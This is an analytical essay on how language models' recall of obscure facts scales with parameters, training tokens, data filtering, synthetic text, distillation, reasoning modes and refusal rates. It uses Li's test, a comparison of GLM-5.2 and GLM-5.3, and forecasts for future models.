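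The divergence also weakens the idea that loss determines factual recall regardless of how a model is trained. Du and colleagues found that loss determined recall among models trained on the same text. Released models differ in their training text and later training, and two that score equally well on a reasoning test can recall very different numbers of facts.

### What the extra tokens bought

Developers trained models on much more text over these years, with Llama 3 using more than ten times as much as LLaMA. If recall at a fixed model size hardly rose, models seem to have learned few obscure facts from the extra tokens.

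The argument is indirect because Li's formula includes release date but not training tokens. It also applies better to small dense models than to large mixtures of experts. Li measured size by total parameters, and by that measure DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter, almost the same ratio as Chinchilla.

If recall followed loss exactly, increasing training text from 1.4 trillion to 15 trillion tokens should have raised scores on Li's test by about 5 points for a model with 8 billion parameters and about 14 points for one with 70 billion. These estimates use the corrected formula, which equates the extra text with growing the models to 18 billion and 630 billion parameters, respectively. The measured trend over the whole period is about 4 points, with an interval from −1 to 11.

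The flat trend for small models is consistent with the loss formula. Most of their remaining loss comes from having few parameters, so more training text would not have helped much. For large models, the gain was probably smaller than loss would predict, though training text may have grown less than tenfold during the period Li covers, which began seven months after LLaMA's release.

Factual recall also varies much more among models of the same size than it does with release date. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B scored as well as a typical model with 250 to 290 billion parameters, while several small Qwen models scored like models about a third of their size. Training can therefore change recall a lot at a fixed size, even though recall did not improve steadily with release date.

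#### Filtered text

The extra tokens changed the mix of training text. Developers filter web pages for quality and add code and mathematics, which can make obscure facts a smaller share of the text. Gu and colleagues theorize that a model of a given size learns only facts above a certain frequency, so more tokens would not help if a fact's frequency stayed the same or fell.

Li's results fit the idea that each fact needs its own repetitions. For little-known places and institutions, models got the name right 30% of the time and the founding or opening year 26% of the time. For prominent ones, the figures were 73% and 47%. Text that mentions a famous bridge repeats its name but rarely gives its opening year. Founding years of towns were harder than the towns' prominence would suggest, probably because they tend to appear only in the history section of an encyclopedia article.

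Filtering could therefore explain much of the flat trend, but nobody has compared these models' recall with how often the facts appeared in their training text.

#### Text written by other models

Synthetic text is a poor source of obscure facts because the model that writes it can only include facts it has learned. When Li asked GPT-5 for questions at various levels of difficulty, about 82% fell in the two easiest tiers. Training on such text would mostly repeat well-known facts.

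Shared mistakes suggest that some developers train heavily on other models' output. Independently trained models almost never give the same wrong answer to a question about an obscure fact. But Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and some other models in 36% to 50% of the cases where it and the other model were both wrong. Li takes this as a sign of such training.

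Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, could improve the small model's reasoning without giving it more room for facts. Xiao and colleagues found that most of the compressed models they tested, including two small Llama 3.2 models, had a lower density, or ability per parameter, than the models they came from. The benchmarks did not test recall separately, so this result shows only that distillation does not reliably increase density.

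#### Refusals

Newer models often decline questions that older ones would have guessed at, which lowers their scores on any test that counts only right answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's test, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the questions on the fifth tier, and Sonnet 4 declined 85%. Taken literally, the scores would imply that Sonnet 4 is about a twentieth the size of its predecessor.

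Refusals probably do not explain the flat trend in open models. The original scoring subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that learned to decline instead of guessing wrongly would have scored higher. The trend was flat under that scoring too, at −0.10 points a month. Refusals could hide a large improvement under both scoring methods only if newer models declined many questions they would have answered correctly.

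Filtering and synthetic text are the most plausible of these explanations, and both concern the kind of text developers added. The released models are therefore evidence that the added text taught few additional obscure facts, but not that the same number of tokens from fact-rich sources would also have taught few.

### Models that share a base

Comparing models built on the same base separates the effect of later training from that of size and training text. Li's data include 30 models tested with and without reasoning, with the same parameters in both tests. Reasoning raised the score of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 17.3 points and that of Claude Opus 4.1 by 14.6. On Li's line, those gains would correspond to models twelve and eight times larger. However, the average gain was only 2.3 points, and reasoning made no difference on the hardest tier. This would be expected if reasoning helps models recall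 facts they have stored but cannot add new ones.

The effect can be small in OpenAI's more expensive "Pro" models. GPT-5 Pro scored only 1.2 points higher than GPT-5. The two almost certainly share a base model, because they gave the same wrong answer in 56% of the cases where both were wrong.

#### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It has the same design as GLM-5.2 but more extensive post-training, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). Post-training is the stage that follows the initial training on text. Here it included about a month of extra reinforcement learning, in which the model practises long tasks and gets rewards for success. Both models have 753 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. These are some of the results in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max) vs. GLM-5.2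 (max)*:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows in business software (AutomationBench-AA) | 28% | 62% |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 51% | 59% |
| Reasoning over long documents (AA-LCR) | 78% | 80% |
| Expert questions in many fields (Humanity's Last Exam) | 41% | 42% |
| Research-level physics (CritPt) | 21% | 19% |
| Knowledge and willingness to decline (AA-Omniscience Index) | 4 | 14 |

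The extra training more than doubled the score on business workflows and barely changed the score on expert questions. The score on AA-Omniscience, which consists of factual questions, rose by 10 points, possibly without any gain in knowledge. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model can improve its score just by declining to answer more often.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 answered 34% of the questions correctly. With an index of 14, it must have answered about 20% incorrectly and declined about 46%. If GLM-5.2 also answered 34% correctly, it would have answered 30% incorrectly, and GLM-5.3 could have made the whole improvement by declining another 10% of the questions instead of answering them incorrectly. The rise in the index is therefore not good evidence that GLM-5.3 recalls more facts.

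Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and the founder of Z.ai, cited GLM-5.3 in arguing that people pay too much attention to parameter counts. In a post of 19 August, which Wolf (2026) shared, Tang wrote that a parameter count is meaningful only alongside other information, such as how much data the developer has. Latent Space's *Death of Params* summarises Tang's argument that memorisation benefits from more parameters, while reasoning benefits from more post-training and greater effective depth. Finding a software vulnerability, for example, can take more than 20 linked steps of inference. In Tang's view, extra total parameters do not help with this once a model knows enough.

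The comparison supports the claim about reasoning, because the same base model improved greatly at long tasks. It does not test the claim about memorisation, since neither the parameter count nor the pretraining text changed. Roberts and colleagues' work on separate optima for facts and code, which Latent Space also cites, is better evidence for that claim.

### What a forecaster can infer

Small models will probably keep improving much faster at reasoning than at recalling obscure facts. If the past trend continues, a model of a given size released two years from now would score about 3 points higher on Li's test, with a range from −1 to 8. The densing law would predict a gain of 31 points. A small model that matches a much larger one in mathematics does not necessarily know as many facts.

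The trend reflects developers' choices, so it could change. A developer who trained a small model on more fact-rich text might do much better than the trend, as the Llama 70B models did for their size. But no known choice of text raises the limit of about 2 bits per parameter by much.

Large models have more room to improve, and recent ones have improved. On the sixth tier of Li's test, GPT-5 scored 43.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so it is unknown whether the improvement came from more parameters. The gain of 16 points for each tenfold increase in size cannot continue for models like these, because they already answer nearly all the questions in the first five tiers correctly. Further gains would come mainly on facts more obscure than most of those Li tested.

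Total parameter count predicts recall better than active parameter count or training compute, and it is still rising. According to Latent Space, two open-weight models, Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3, had 2 to 3 trillion parameters by August 2026. Testing them would show whether Li's line holds beyond 1.6 trillion.

Forecasters should also check how often a model declines to answer. Some of the 40-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on the closed-book questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard* may reflect caution rather than less knowledge. When the small GPT-5 models failed to answer one of Li's harder questions correctly, they gave a wrong answer only 3% to 4% of the time and otherwise declined, whereas GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer 98% to 99% of the time in such cases. A future small model could therefore close part of the gap by guessing more.
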